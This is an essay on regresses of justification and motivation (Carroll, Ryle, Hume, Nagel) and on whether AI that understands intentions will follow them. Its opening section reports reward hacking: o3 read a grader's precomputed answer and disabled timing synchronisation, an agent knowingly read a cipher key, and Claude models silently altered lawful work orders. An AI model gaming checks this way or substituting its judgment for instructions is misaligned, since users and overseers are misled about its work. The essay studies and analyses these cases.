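# The regress of justification and the regress of motivation in arguments about AI goals

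## Justifying a step and being moved to take it

An infinite regress is a series with a first member but no last one, because each member requires another. Two kinds appear in arguments about the goals of artificial intelligence (AI). A regress of justification arises if every reason for drawing a conclusion needs a further reason. The best-known example is a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which one character insists on writing down every rule of inference as a further premise. A regress of motivation arises if every desire or command needs another to make the agent act on it.

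Writers on AI risk use Carroll's point, or similar ones, when they ask whether a machine that understands what its designers meant will act on that understanding. Carroll wrote about what entitles a person to draw a conclusion. This seems to be a different question from what gets a machine or a person to act, but the two are easy to confuse because their regresses have the same structure.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes the kind of case these arguments are about. METR asked o3, an OpenAI language model, to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Scoring software would time the kernel and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3 produced code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned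 it. The code also disabled the synchronisation that the timer depended on, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR then asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" in all ten trials.

A model's answer to a question asked afterwards shows only that it could recognise the user's intention, and on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted. In a case from *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to work at a computer's command line, the agent recognised the problem before it submitted its solution. It had to break a cipher from the outside, and it remarked in its reasoning that its current solution cheated by reading the key directly and that it needed to fix this. It then submitted the solution anyway, reasoning that the instructions did not prohibit access to the key. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants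 optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives some idea of how common this is. In 404 of the 681 runs in which agents cheated, they identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid in their own text. In 291 of those 404 runs, they presented the shortcut as a success, so the number that recognised a problem is much smaller.

There was surely good reason for o3 to do what the user meant, since the user wanted a kernel that really did the computation and nothing obvious weighed against supplying one. What would have caused o3 to supply one is a separate question, and METR looks for the answer in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating where that earned one. Someone could therefore list every consideration in favour of writing a kernel that did the computation, and get o3 to agree with each, without learning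 what o3 would write.

### Normative and motivating reasons

Justification is whatever makes it correct or reasonable to draw a conclusion or perform an action. Motivation is whatever causes an agent to act, whether or not the action is justified. Philosophers of action make nearly the same distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, and motivating reasons, for which somebody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister, the Chancellor, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. If she does it because the tax will reduce child obesity, the same reason justifies the tax and motivates her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may still be a good idea, but its merits are not why she introduced it. An assistant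 that followed its user's intention only because doing so had scored well in training would resemble the corrupt Chancellor, and nobody could tell this from its good conduct alone.

In weakness of will, a person does not take the justified action at all. A smoker concludes that he ought to stop, for reasons he accepts, and lights another cigarette because he craves it. Spielthenner (2016), in *Justifying Practical Reasons*, makes the general point that a person can have a justifying reason for doing something and still not do it. Spielthenner also holds that people who smoked before anyone knew that smoking causes cancer had no justification for giving it up, because they had no reason to believe it was dangerous. Early failures of AI systems resemble this second case. METR gives the example of an AI that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The AI had no general knowledge of what the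 objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting a loophole.

o3 looks more like the smoker who knows, though the likeness has a limit. The weak-willed smoker usually wants to stop as well, and the craving wins. o3's answers give no sign whether some inclination to follow the user lost out or whether there was none to begin with.

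Motivation in the causal sense includes more than motivating reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so his belief in her infidelity explains the killing, not the infidelity itself. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explanatory reasons from motivating ones, and uses "motivating reason" only for the considerations in light of which a person acts. That definition excludes goals, desires and emotions such as Othello's jealousy, but these all count as motivation in the causal sense, as do the lasting effects of a machine's training.

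Justification is also complicated, because reasons can conflict. Someone may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone else. Other reasons might likewise outweigh a user's intention, so an assistant that departs from it may still be justified. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 language models clear and lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often the models altered the instructions without mentioning it. When AlShikh challenged 65 such alterations by Anthropic's Claude models, the model admitted to substituting its own judgment in about three-quarters of them. Admissions made under questioning are weak evidence of what caused the original drafts. If the admissions are accurate, though, the Claude models failed differently from o3, because they reached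 a different conclusion about what to write and acted on it, whereas o3 offered no rival view of what the user should have had.

### Vicious and harmless regresses

Some infinite series are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, for example, and few people consider this a problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* contrasts this with a story about a bag of sugar. Anne has none, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last person, who now has one bag fewer. If it never ends, everyone in it has only borrowed a bag and passed it on, so Anne's sugar has no original source.

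The cases differ in the direction of dependence. The number 3 does not depend on 4, but Breanna cannot lend a bag until Craig has lent her one. A regress is vicious when the whole series would have to be complete before the first step could happen, and harmless when the first step does not depend on the later ones, which follow from it.

Suppose an agent could act on a command only after acting on another command that told it to obey the first. It would need a third command before it could act on the second, and so on, so it would never act. If the agent instead simply acts on the command, an observer can afterwards describe it as obeying a command to obey commands, and a further command to obey that one. These descriptions can also go on forever, but they don't stop the agent from acting.

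Whether a regress is vicious can also depend on what the series was supposed to explain. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an endless chain can explain each of its members by the next one and still leave unexplained why the chain has any members at all. Chains of reasons are similar. In one of Spielthenner's examples, someone wants to buy sports shoes in order to exercise, wants to exercise in order to lower his blood pressure, and wants that in order to prevent a stroke, and a questioner can always ask "why?" again. If justification required a finished chain, he might never be justified in buying the shoes, but he could still walk into the shop. The question of what caused him to walk there may or may not raise a regress of its own.

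### A three-part agent

A simple model of an agent makes the difference easier to understand. The agent has a store of beliefs, dispositions to infer, and a decision rule that turns its beliefs into a choice of action. A disposition is a standing tendency to pass from one state to another, not a statement in the store.

Take such an agent and give it METR's kernel task with two options. Suppose that an honest kernel would score 0.6 and the shortcut would score 1, and that the store holds both facts along with a description of the task. The agent's dispositions carry it from the description to a further belief, that the user did not mean the shortcut. The decision rule then picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

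EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

The sum is over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that *a* leads to *o*, and V(*o*) is the value that the rule assigns to *o*. If V is the score, the agent takes the shortcut, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.6 for the honest kernel. If V is 1 for outcomes the user meant and 0 for all others, the agent writes the honest kernel, which then has an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for the shortcut. The two versions of the agent have the same beliefs and make the same inferences. Even the version that cheats could use its belief about the user, for example to predict whether a human grader would object.

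Carroll's dialogue is about moving from some beliefs to others, whereas the dispute over AI goals is mostly about an agent's decision rule and whether anything else in the agent constrains it.

Dividing the agent in this way is a modelling choice that some philosophers reject. It is close to Donald Davidson's 1963 account, in which an intentional action is a bodily movement caused, in the right way, by a belief and a "pro-attitude", roughly a desire. Critics reply that a person's reasons are not states of mind, since Othello, for example, deliberates about what Desdemona has done and not about his own beliefs. Someone could accept this objection about what reasons are and still use the model to describe what causes actions.

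An example adapted from Warren Quinn, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more troublesome. A man turns on a radio because he has a brute disposition to do so, though he sees nothing good about doing it. He moves, but he hardly seems to act for a reason, and a decision rule cut off from every judgement about what is worth doing may be no better than his disposition. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) go further towards joining what the model separates. They call deliberation practical partly because "reflection about action itself directly moves people to act". If they are right, then in people, at least, concluding what to do and being moved to do it may be a single process.

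In a trained language model, the three parts are roles that a single network fills, and it is an open question how independently they can vary. For example, engineers do not install a decision rule in o3 as a separate component, and the same network produces both its statements about the user and its code.

### The dispute about AI

One side in the argument over AI risk holds that understanding an intention brings no motivation to follow it. On this view, a machine could correctly understand what its designers meant and be indifferent to it, which is one idea behind the slogan "knows, but doesn't care". The other side holds that a system able to understand the intention would follow it. Some on this side think that such intelligence includes a grasp of what is worth doing. Others think that the ability to interpret an instruction is the same ability that steers the system's behaviour. Lu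 (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, treats working out what is right and intending to do it as separate requirements for an AI to have an ethics of its own.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the sceptical side its standard premise, the orthogonality thesis. On this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is about which agents are possible and leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build.

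The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the view that beliefs never move an agent to act without a desire. It supports the orthogonality thesis because it rules out the possibility that a very intelligent agent would acquire beliefs that move it by themselves. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory were false, for instance if great intelligence did not guarantee that an agent would acquire the motivating beliefs.

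Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it. That motivation can be weak, so an internalist can allow that the smoker's judgement moves him a little and his craving moves him more. The view covers only judgements about what one ought to do oneself. When o3 answered that its plan did not fit the user's intention, it made a judgement about the user, so internalism does not apply.

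## Carroll's regress and what it shows about inference

The three-part agent keeps its dispositions to infer separate from its store of beliefs. The case for separating them goes back to Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895. In their introduction to a volume of essays with the same title, Moktefi and Abeles (2016) note that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime and that no solution has won general acceptance since. Much of the disagreement is about what the problem is.

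### The dialogue

Carroll took his characters from Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher who argued that Achilles could never catch a tortoise because he would first have to cover infinitely many distances. In Carroll's version Achilles has caught the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise then offers him a different course, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps. It consists of an argument from Euclid's geometry:

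A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.

Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that a reader might accept A and B and yet not accept a further, hypothetical statement:

C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles also agrees that such a reader is not yet logically required to accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to treat it as that reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

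Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, and it does so once he has written C in his notebook. He then expects it to accept Z, but the Tortoise replies that someone might accept A, B and C and still not see that if all three are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down this conditional as D. The Tortoise accepts D, but still not Z. Achilles protests that Logic would now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise answers, "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down", and has him add this further step as E. Some months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

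The series continues because each hypothetical covers only the premises before it. C is about A and B. Once C is added, the argument has three premises, and the Tortoise can ask whether Z follows from all three. Achilles answers with D, which becomes a fourth premise. The Tortoise eventually accepts everything Achilles puts to it except Z, so he can never find a missing premise that would explain its refusal.

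### Premises and rules

Logicians define a derivation as a finite list of sentences, each of which is a premise or comes from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. A rule permits a reasoner to write a sentence of one form after sentences of certain other forms. Modus ponens, for example, permits a reasoner to write Q after P and "if P then Q".

In a system with premises and no rules, every line of a derivation has to be a premise, so the system yields only the sentences that someone put into it. Let C₁ be Carroll's C, let C₂ be his D, and so on, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then":

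Cₙ₊₁ = (A ∧ B ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → Z

Each of these sentences contains Z as a part, but none of them is Z. Even if Achilles could write down all of them, his notebook would contain neither Z nor a derivation of it. Carroll's regress differs in this way from Zeno's, where Achilles can catch the Tortoise because infinitely many shrinking distances can add up to a finite one.

With conjunction introduction and modus ponens, the derivation takes two steps. The first rule gives A ∧ B from A and B, and the second gives Z from A ∧ B and C₁. The later hypotheticals are unnecessary, and in a system with rules for "all", so is C₁. Let *a* and *b* be the lengths of the two sides and *c* the length of the base. In Euclid's construction, both sides are equal to the base. Since A is about all lengths, universal instantiation, the rule for passing from a general statement to one of its cases, gives (*a* = *c*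 ∧ *b* = *c*) → *a* = *b*. B supplies *a* = *c* ∧ *b* = *c*, and modus ponens then gives *a* = *b*, which is Z.

Some systems have rules and no axioms at all. In natural deduction, a reasoner may assume P, derive Q from it, and then write "if P then Q" and drop the assumption. Suppose that she assumes P ∧ (P → Q). She separates the two halves, applies modus ponens to get Q, and drops the assumption, which leaves

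(P ∧ (P → Q)) → Q

This sentence now depends on no premises, and it is the kind of hypothetical the Tortoise keeps asking for. Rules can therefore be used to derive hypotheticals without premises, but nothing can be derived from hypotheticals without a rule. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, reports an argument by Neil Tennant that Carroll's regress cannot start once modus ponens is a natural deduction rule.

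Carroll's only known comment on the dialogue comes close to this diagnosis. He told the editor of *Mind* that the truth of the if-clause, the truth of the then-clause and the validity of the sequence are three distinct propositions. Engel takes him to be separating premises from rules. But Carroll still calls the validity of the sequence a proposition, so the Tortoise can ask Achilles to write it down. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, explains this historically, saying that Carroll and his contemporaries, including Bertrand Russell, treated logic as having a single level and that the modern idea of a formal system with separate rules matured only decades later.

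However, the formal contrast does not settle everything. A textbook that lists modus ponens as a rule permits the inference to Z, but someone still has to write Z down, and a reader could ask why she should follow the textbook.

### What the regress is about

A regress of justification arises if nobody may infer Z from A and B without first having a justified belief that A and B support Z, and if that belief must itself be inferred. The further inference then needs a justified belief about its own validity, and so on, so nobody is ever entitled to a conclusion. W. V. Quine used a regress of this kind against the view, which he attributed to Rudolf Carnap, that logical truths hold by convention. If people adopt the convention that any sentences of the forms P and "if P then Q" imply the matching Q, someone applying it to two particular sentences must observe that they have these forms and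 then infer from the convention that they imply a third. That inference is itself an instance of modus ponens, so modus ponens cannot get its authority from the convention. Paul Boghossian, whom Engel quotes, concludes that a thinker must at some point be able to reach a justified conclusion by using a rule without first knowing anything about it.

Gilbert Ryle was interested in a different gap, between being able to state a rule and being able to apply it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that one follows from the other. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns and recites this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows, and a second hypothetical doesn't help either. Ryle identifies this as Carroll's puzzle and thinks it extends far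 beyond logic. A clever chess player could teach a stupid opponent every maxim he knows, and the opponent might recite them all perfectly but still play badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim at the right moment or doesn't see how it applies. A further maxim about how to apply the others would also need applying. Ryle's way out of this application regress is to say that knowing a rule is knowing how to do something, an ability people show by making good moves and sound inferences.

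This argument is not about justification. A player who made excellent moves but could not defend any of them would still know how to play. Ryle's pupil also differs from the Tortoise because he cannot draw the conclusion, while the Tortoise apparently just declines to.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, survey a sharper version of Carroll's regress that Saul Kripke devised in the 1970s and Romina Birman later developed. It concerns someone who cannot see that a universal statement implies its instances. She believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but she has no idea what colour it is. A friend tells her that all universal statements imply their instances. She believes him but still cannot tell what colour the raven is. To use what he told her, she would have to pass from "all universal statements imply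 their instances" to "this universal statement implies its instances", which is an inference of the kind she cannot make.

As a matter of logic, no argument that starts from her beliefs and uses only the rules she can already use will reach the conclusion. Hearing the principle might still make her catch on, as pupils often do. Defenders of Kripke's argument reply that a pill or a blow to the head might have the same effect, and they ask what would make the change rational.

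Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules raise a related difficulty about correctness. Any rule stated in words can be interpreted in odd ways, and so can any further sentence meant to fix the interpretation. Engel illustrates this with a rule he calls "schmodus ponens", which is the same as modus ponens except in geometry, where it forbids the conclusion. The Tortoise's conduct fits this rule. Wittgenstein responded that following a rule does not consist in interpreting it. Engel admits that this reading is far-fetched as an account of what Carroll had in mind. Wittgenstein's argument is about what makes a use of a rule right or wrong, whereas Ryle's is about what a person needs in order to use a rule at all.

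According to what Boghossian calls the taking condition, a thinker makes an inference only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, explains the condition's appeal with John Broome's example of a depressed person in whom happy thoughts regularly bring on unhappy ones. Nobody would ask whether the happy thought was good evidence for the unhappy one, because the person was not reasoning. A reasoner can be criticized for relying on poor evidence, even when she is right. Suppose someone who has never heard of Fermat's Last Theorem passes straight from "*x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2" to "*xⁿ* + *yⁿ* is not equal to *zⁿ*". The theorem guarantees that the premise supports the conclusion, but she is not justified in drawing it. If reasoners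 take their premises to support their conclusions, her mistake is that she has no grounds for taking this premise to support this conclusion.

Taking A and B to support Z looks like a belief, and a belief that helps produce a conclusion looks like a premise. If it is a premise, the reasoner must take the enlarged set of premises to support Z, which adds another premise. Pavese calls this a structural regress and distinguishes it from the regress of justification. Someone could be justified, without any inference, in taking A and B to support Z, which would end the regress of justification. But to count as inferring Z, she would still have to take A, B and this belief together to support it.

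### Ways of stopping it

The most common answer is that a reasoner has a rule of inference as a disposition. A person disposed to infer Q from P and "if P then Q" needs no premise telling her to do so, and her disposition, unlike a sentence, does not need to be applied. This answers Ryle's problem well, but people also have dispositions to reason badly. Someone might regularly infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", even though a burst pipe could have wet the street. This inference does not lead to a regress either. Pavese points out that the depressed person's thoughts also follow a rule, from happy to unhappy, and that this does nothing to justify them. Engel finds the same gap in Michael Dummett's discussion of Wittgenstein, since learning that we have a habit of using modus ponens does not tell us whether to keep it.

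Boghossian tries to close the gap by appealing to meaning. If having the concept "if" requires a disposition to use modus ponens, then people may use modus ponens blamelessly before they can defend it. This would distinguish modus ponens from the fallacy about the wet street, since nobody has to reason that way to understand "if". But some logicians, including advocates of a system called the Logic of Paradox, reject modus ponens and seem to understand the word perfectly well. Fairbank and Hlobil observe that if understanding logical words requires reasoning in particular ways, it becomes hard to treat disputes between rival logics as genuine disagreements.

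Richard Fumerton keeps a much stricter standard. He is an internalist, which means roughly that he thinks a belief's justification must be accessible to the believer. In *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise* (2015), he holds that, ideally, a person who believes P on the basis of evidence E needs a justified belief in E and a justified belief that E makes P probable, where entailment is the strongest way E can do this. Critics reply that he has granted the Tortoise its demand. If the belief that E makes P probable rests on further evidence, the person needs a justified belief about how that evidence bears on it, and so on.

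The series ends if she can recognise some connections between evidence and conclusion without inferring them. Fumerton traces basic justification to direct acquaintance, and a person directly acquainted with the connection between E and P would need no further evidence for it. Laurence BonJour gives a plausible example. Either David or Jennifer ate the last piece of cake, and Jennifer did not. Anyone who understands these two statements can see that David ate it, and naming the rule would add nothing. Engel is unpersuaded because intuitions can also be wrong, and a person may be unable to tell from the inside when they are.

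If the regress is about justification, Fumerton's answer is stronger than its critics allow. His requirement is a condition on justified belief, and people can make inferences without meeting it, so it does not stop anyone from reaching Z. For the same reason, it offers little help with application, because someone might be directly acquainted with the fact that A and B entail Z and, like the Tortoise, still not believe Z. Besson (2021), in *Carroll's Regress, Guidance and Explicit Representation*, goes further in Fumerton's direction. She reports wide agreement that Carroll-style regresses rule out internalism about the justification of logical principles, but argues that they do not.

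Other philosophers give up the taking condition and allow inference to be blind. Pavese counts Sinan Dogramaci, Luis Rosa and Crispin Wright among them. A dilemma about what taking could be supports their view. If taking is a belief, the regress returns. If it is some other state, such as a disposition, defenders of the condition have to explain how it can make a conclusion reasonable when it is not itself reasonable or unreasonable. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that moving the process below the level of conscious thought would not rescue the taking condition, and concludes that we should drop it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* allows that a reasoner treats her premises as supporting her conclusion, but only in the trivial sense that she infers the conclusion from them.

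Pavese objects that blind reasoners are hard to tell apart from the depressed person. One reply, by Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, is that reasoning has the function of producing fitting attitudes and is defective when it fails to. Pavese thinks this postpones the problem, since they still need to explain what makes reasoning suited to this function. Her objection is a demand for an explanation rather than a refutation, because blind reasoners might well reason correctly or incorrectly even if nobody has yet explained why.

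Pavese's own solution keeps the taking condition but denies that taking is a premise. She compares reasoning to a pair of wheels geared so that the second turns twice for each turn of the first. If the first turns four times, the second turns eight. The factor of two helps to explain the eight, but it is a feature of the mechanism, not an input. In her view, taking the premises to support the conclusion is likewise part of the structure of reasoning. Her main evidence is linguistic. Someone who says "Mary is English; therefore, she is brave" presupposes that the second statement follows from the first, without asserting this as a third statement. The Tortoise challenges the presupposition each time, which forces Achilles to convert it into a premise, and the longer argument then has a new presupposition. This account describes the dialogue very well, but extending it from spoken arguments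 to private reasoning is less secure, because it assumes that the two have the same structure.

Simchen tries to beat the Tortoise on its own terms, with a hypothetical that does not leave itself out:

C′. If A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true.

Suppose the Tortoise accepts A, B and C′ but does not accept that Z must be true if all three are. That claim is C′ itself, so the Tortoise would both accept C′ and not accept it, which is impossible.

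Simchen acknowledges that this kind of self-reference is dangerous. Let M be "the moon is made of green cheese", and let C† be the sentence (A ∧ B ∧ C†) → M. Assume A, B and C†. Modus ponens gives M. Dropping these assumptions leaves (A ∧ B ∧ C†) → M, which is C†, now proved from no premises. Add the harmless A and B, and M follows. This is a form of Curry's paradox, and it would let anyone prove anything. Simchen avoids it with two hypotheticals, each of which mentions A, B and the other hypothetical. If Z follows from A, B and one of these, it also follows from the larger set that includes both. The Tortoise therefore cannot consistently accept either hypothetical while denying that Z follows from the larger set.

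The repair weakens the argument, though. With C′, the statement the Tortoise accepts is the same one it does not accept. With the pair, the two statements are different, and the Tortoise contradicts itself only if it draws the simple inference from one to the other, but it will not draw simple inferences.

Simchen considers another objection, that the Tortoise could accept a rule as true without accepting it as a guide, much as Ryle's pupil does. He answers that there is no independent reason to believe in two kinds of acceptance, and that acknowledging a licence is the same thing as regarding the behaviour as licensed. For Simchen, a rule represents a pattern of behaviour and is not part of the behaviour. On this view, the Tortoise's failure to draw the conclusion may be of psychological interest, but it does not threaten logic. Even if Simchen is right, the self-citing premise shows at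 most that the Tortoise's position is incoherent. It does not produce Z, because in the system without rules C′ is only another premise.

Wieland (2013), in *What Carroll's Tortoise Actually Proves*, reads the dialogue in terms of requirements of rationality, which demand that people have certain attitudes given their other attitudes. Wieland rejects two existing accounts of what Carroll-style arguments prove about such requirements and defends a third. Engel's discussion shows why the question is difficult. Suppose the requirement is that you ought (to believe Q, if you believe P and believe that if P then Q). The "ought" covers everything in the brackets, so a person can comply by giving up P, and the requirement alone does not require her to believe Q. The Tortoise could accept the requirement, have Achilles write it down with the other premises, and still not believe Q. Believing that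 one ought to be consistent is one more belief, and a person can hold it without complying. This does not show that the requirement is false or that the Tortoise is reasonable.

Engel thinks that even when a reasoner agrees that she is justified in believing Z, we still have to explain what causes her to believe it. This is a question about motivation, and it arises here even though the reasoning is about triangles rather than action.

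### What premises cannot replace

The writers who disagree about taking, acquaintance and self-citation mostly agree that adding premises to the notebook cannot replace the ability to infer. Storing a description of that ability does not give it to a reasoner who lacks it. The description is also unnecessary for a reasoner who has the ability, since people made inferences before Aristotle wrote any logic down.

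This agreement leaves open which inferences are justified, because bad rules stop the regress just as well as good ones. A system's only rule might permit inferring P from Q and "if P then Q". Given that the street is wet and that if it rained, the street is wet, the system concludes in one step that it rained. The Tortoise has no more chance to interrupt this step than it has with modus ponens. Logicians prefer modus ponens because, on the usual account of "if", it never leads from truths to a falsehood, while the other rule sometimes does. Any proof of this must itself use some rules of inference.

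## Regresses about ends and desires

Someone might ask Spielthenner's buyer of sports shoes where his series of wants ends, or how wanting exercise leads him to go to the shop. Each question can start a regress, though not one about drawing conclusions.

### Ends for the sake of other ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people pursue some activities for the sake of others, as when they make bridles for riding and cavalry ride for victory. He argues that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, because this regress of ends would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain".

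To stop the regress, each chain needs an end that people want for itself, but this doesn't imply that all chains stop at the same end. Aristotle thinks happiness is the chief good, but he argues for this separately and allows that there may be several final ends. He also notes that people want some things, such as honour and pleasure, both for themselves and for the sake of happiness.

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, he has no answer. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure, and there too the questions run out. Hume's argument can be set out as follows:

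1. Whatever a person wants, he wants either for the sake of something else or on its own account.
2. A series of things that he wants for the sake of something else cannot go on forever.
3. So he wants something on its own account.
4. Reason can account for a want only by showing that its object leads to something else he wants.
5. So reason cannot account for what he wants on its own account.
6. If reason cannot account for a want, it comes from sentiment.
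7. So his ultimate ends come from sentiment.

The regress supports Hume's argument only up to line 3, and even there he needs to rule out circles. For example, a man might want health in order to work, and work in order to pay for the treatment that keeps him healthy. The conclusion about sentiment depends on line 4, which a rationalist can deny. She might think that we can recognise by reason that pain is bad without considering what it leads to.

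Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with an endless series. Suppose that each thing is worth exactly as much as whatever it leads to, so that

V(exercise) = V(health) = V(work) = V(money) = …

If the series ends in pleasure, and pleasure is worth 1, everything before it is worth 1 too. If the series never ends or forms a circle, the equations hold when everything in it is worth 1, but they also hold when everything is worth 0 or −5, so they cannot determine whether exercise is worth the trouble.

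### Asking for a justification and asking for a cause

Someone who asks "Why do you want that?" may be asking for a justification or for a cause. Hume's man cannot say why he hates pain, but a biologist could point out that animals that disliked injury were more likely to survive. This is a cause of his hatred and not a further end, since he does not hate pain for the sake of his ancestors' survival. That cause has earlier causes in turn, but they do not make avoiding pain any less an ultimate end.

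The regress still shows that at least one of a person's wants must have arisen other than as a means to something he already wanted. If all his wants had to arise that way, he could never acquire a first one. The first want may have been inborn, but the argument does not rule out that a belief produced it.

Thomas Nagel defended this last possibility in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished "motivated" desires, which people reach by deliberation, from unmotivated ones. Pigden explains in *A Niggle at Nagel* that Nagel grants that anyone who acts for the sake of his future happiness desires to be happy in future. But Nagel thinks we can ascribe this desire to him just because the thought of his future happiness moves him, so the desire need not be a cause of his action. Pigden replies that this does not show that people can act without a causally active desire. By analogy,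 if a man has sunburn, it follows that he has been in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn.

Pigden illustrates what is at stake with a rational mantis from Mars that likes the taste of human brains. If beliefs can move an agent by themselves, the mantis's belief that it is wrong to eat Pigden's brain might stop it. If they cannot, it might hold the belief, make no mistake in reasoning, and eat his brain anyway.

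When we ask for a justification, an ultimate end has to be worth wanting, and wanting it for itself hardly seems enough. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, imagines someone whose most urgent intrinsic desire is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. This desire ends the series of questions without showing that howling is a sensible thing to want. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, calls the general difficulty the grounding problem. Humeans say that reasons pass from ends to means, and their critics reply that there must first be a reason for the end.

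Warren Quinn imagines a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios to argue that Humeans have no source of reasons to offer. Hubin, who defends the Humean view, replies that such a disposition is not yet a desire in the relevant sense, since a person may be disposed to fall asleep at department meetings without valuing sleep there. But Hubin suspects that Quinn would have the same doubt even if the man also enjoyed turning on radios and regretted missing a chance to do so.

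Hume's wording fits both readings. An end that is "desirable on its own account" sounds like one worth wanting, but he then describes a cause when he calls taste, as opposed to reason, the "first spring or impulse to desire and volition".

### From the drink to the coin

An agent with an ultimate end still has to act on it. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* discusses Nagel's example of a thirsty person at a vending machine. Thirst might move her to drink, but it is less obvious how it moves her to put a coin in a slot. She also needs to believe that the coin will get her a drink, and Nagel thinks we still lack an account of how the belief and the thirst combine to produce the action.

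One suggestion is that people have a standing desire to take the means to their ends. Finlay notes that natural selection would favour creatures with this desire. But suppose they need this desire because no desire for an end can by itself move anyone to take the means. Let D₀ be the thirsty person's desire for a soda. To act on it she needs D₁, a desire to take the means to getting a soda. Inserting the coin is also a means to satisfying D₁, so by the same supposition she needs D₂, a desire to take the means to satisfying D₁. In general, Dₙ cannot move her without Dₙ₊₁, so she never inserts the coin. This is the regress of motivation, and it is vicious. A single desire to take the means to all her ends, including the end of satisfying that very desire, would not solve the problem, because on this supposition it cannot move her by itself either.

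A defender of the standing desire could reply that inserting the coin is itself taking the means, not a further means to satisfying D₁, just as flipping the switch is turning on the light in Davidson's example. D₁ could then move her directly once she recognised inserting the coin as a case of what she wanted. This stops the regress, but only by letting a desire and a belief produce an action without a further desire. If D₁ can do this, it is hard to see why D₀ could not have done it at the start.

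Finlay describes two other accounts that avoid the regress. People may be disposed to take what they believe is a means to an end they want. Or wanting the end and having that belief may produce a new desire for the means, which then moves them. In both accounts, the connection is a disposition and not another thing the person wants.

Nagel agrees that the connection is not another desire. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Nagel compares desires, as the material of practical reasoning, with beliefs, as the material of theoretical reasoning, and says that "something besides desire" explains how reasons function. But he doubts that a mere disposition is enough. If it were, a disposition to pour away one's water when thirsty would make that action intelligible too. Because people find the coin intelligible but the wasted water baffling, Nagel concludes that the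 difference must come from a principle of practical reason.

Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion from a different case. In a passage quoted in Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, she imagines a being that can work out which actions would bring about its ends but is not moved to take them. The being reasons about causes as well as anyone, so skill at such reasoning cannot be what moves people to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard and Nagel think people are sometimes moved by recognising the instrumental principle, the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends.

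These arguments conflate whether a disposition can cause action with whether it is rational to have. Nagel's comparison shows that a Humean who cites a disposition has not yet explained why it is the rational one to have. It does not show that dispositions fail to cause action, since the strange disposition would move a thirsty person to waste her water as effectively as the ordinary one moves her to insert a coin. Finlay describes the rationalists' complaint in much the same way. He says they want an account on which people can act because they see that an action is appropriate, and that they could leave any missing psychological details to cognitive scientists.

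Rationalists also face the regress if accepting the instrumental principle is just another state that must itself be applied. Nagel speaks of general desires that "embody" our acceptance of such principles, and in *Nagel's Internalism* Piper objects that this concedes far too much to the Humean. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that empiricists such as Hume cannot explain how the principle guides anyone, and that traditional rationalists cannot explain how it motivates anyone.

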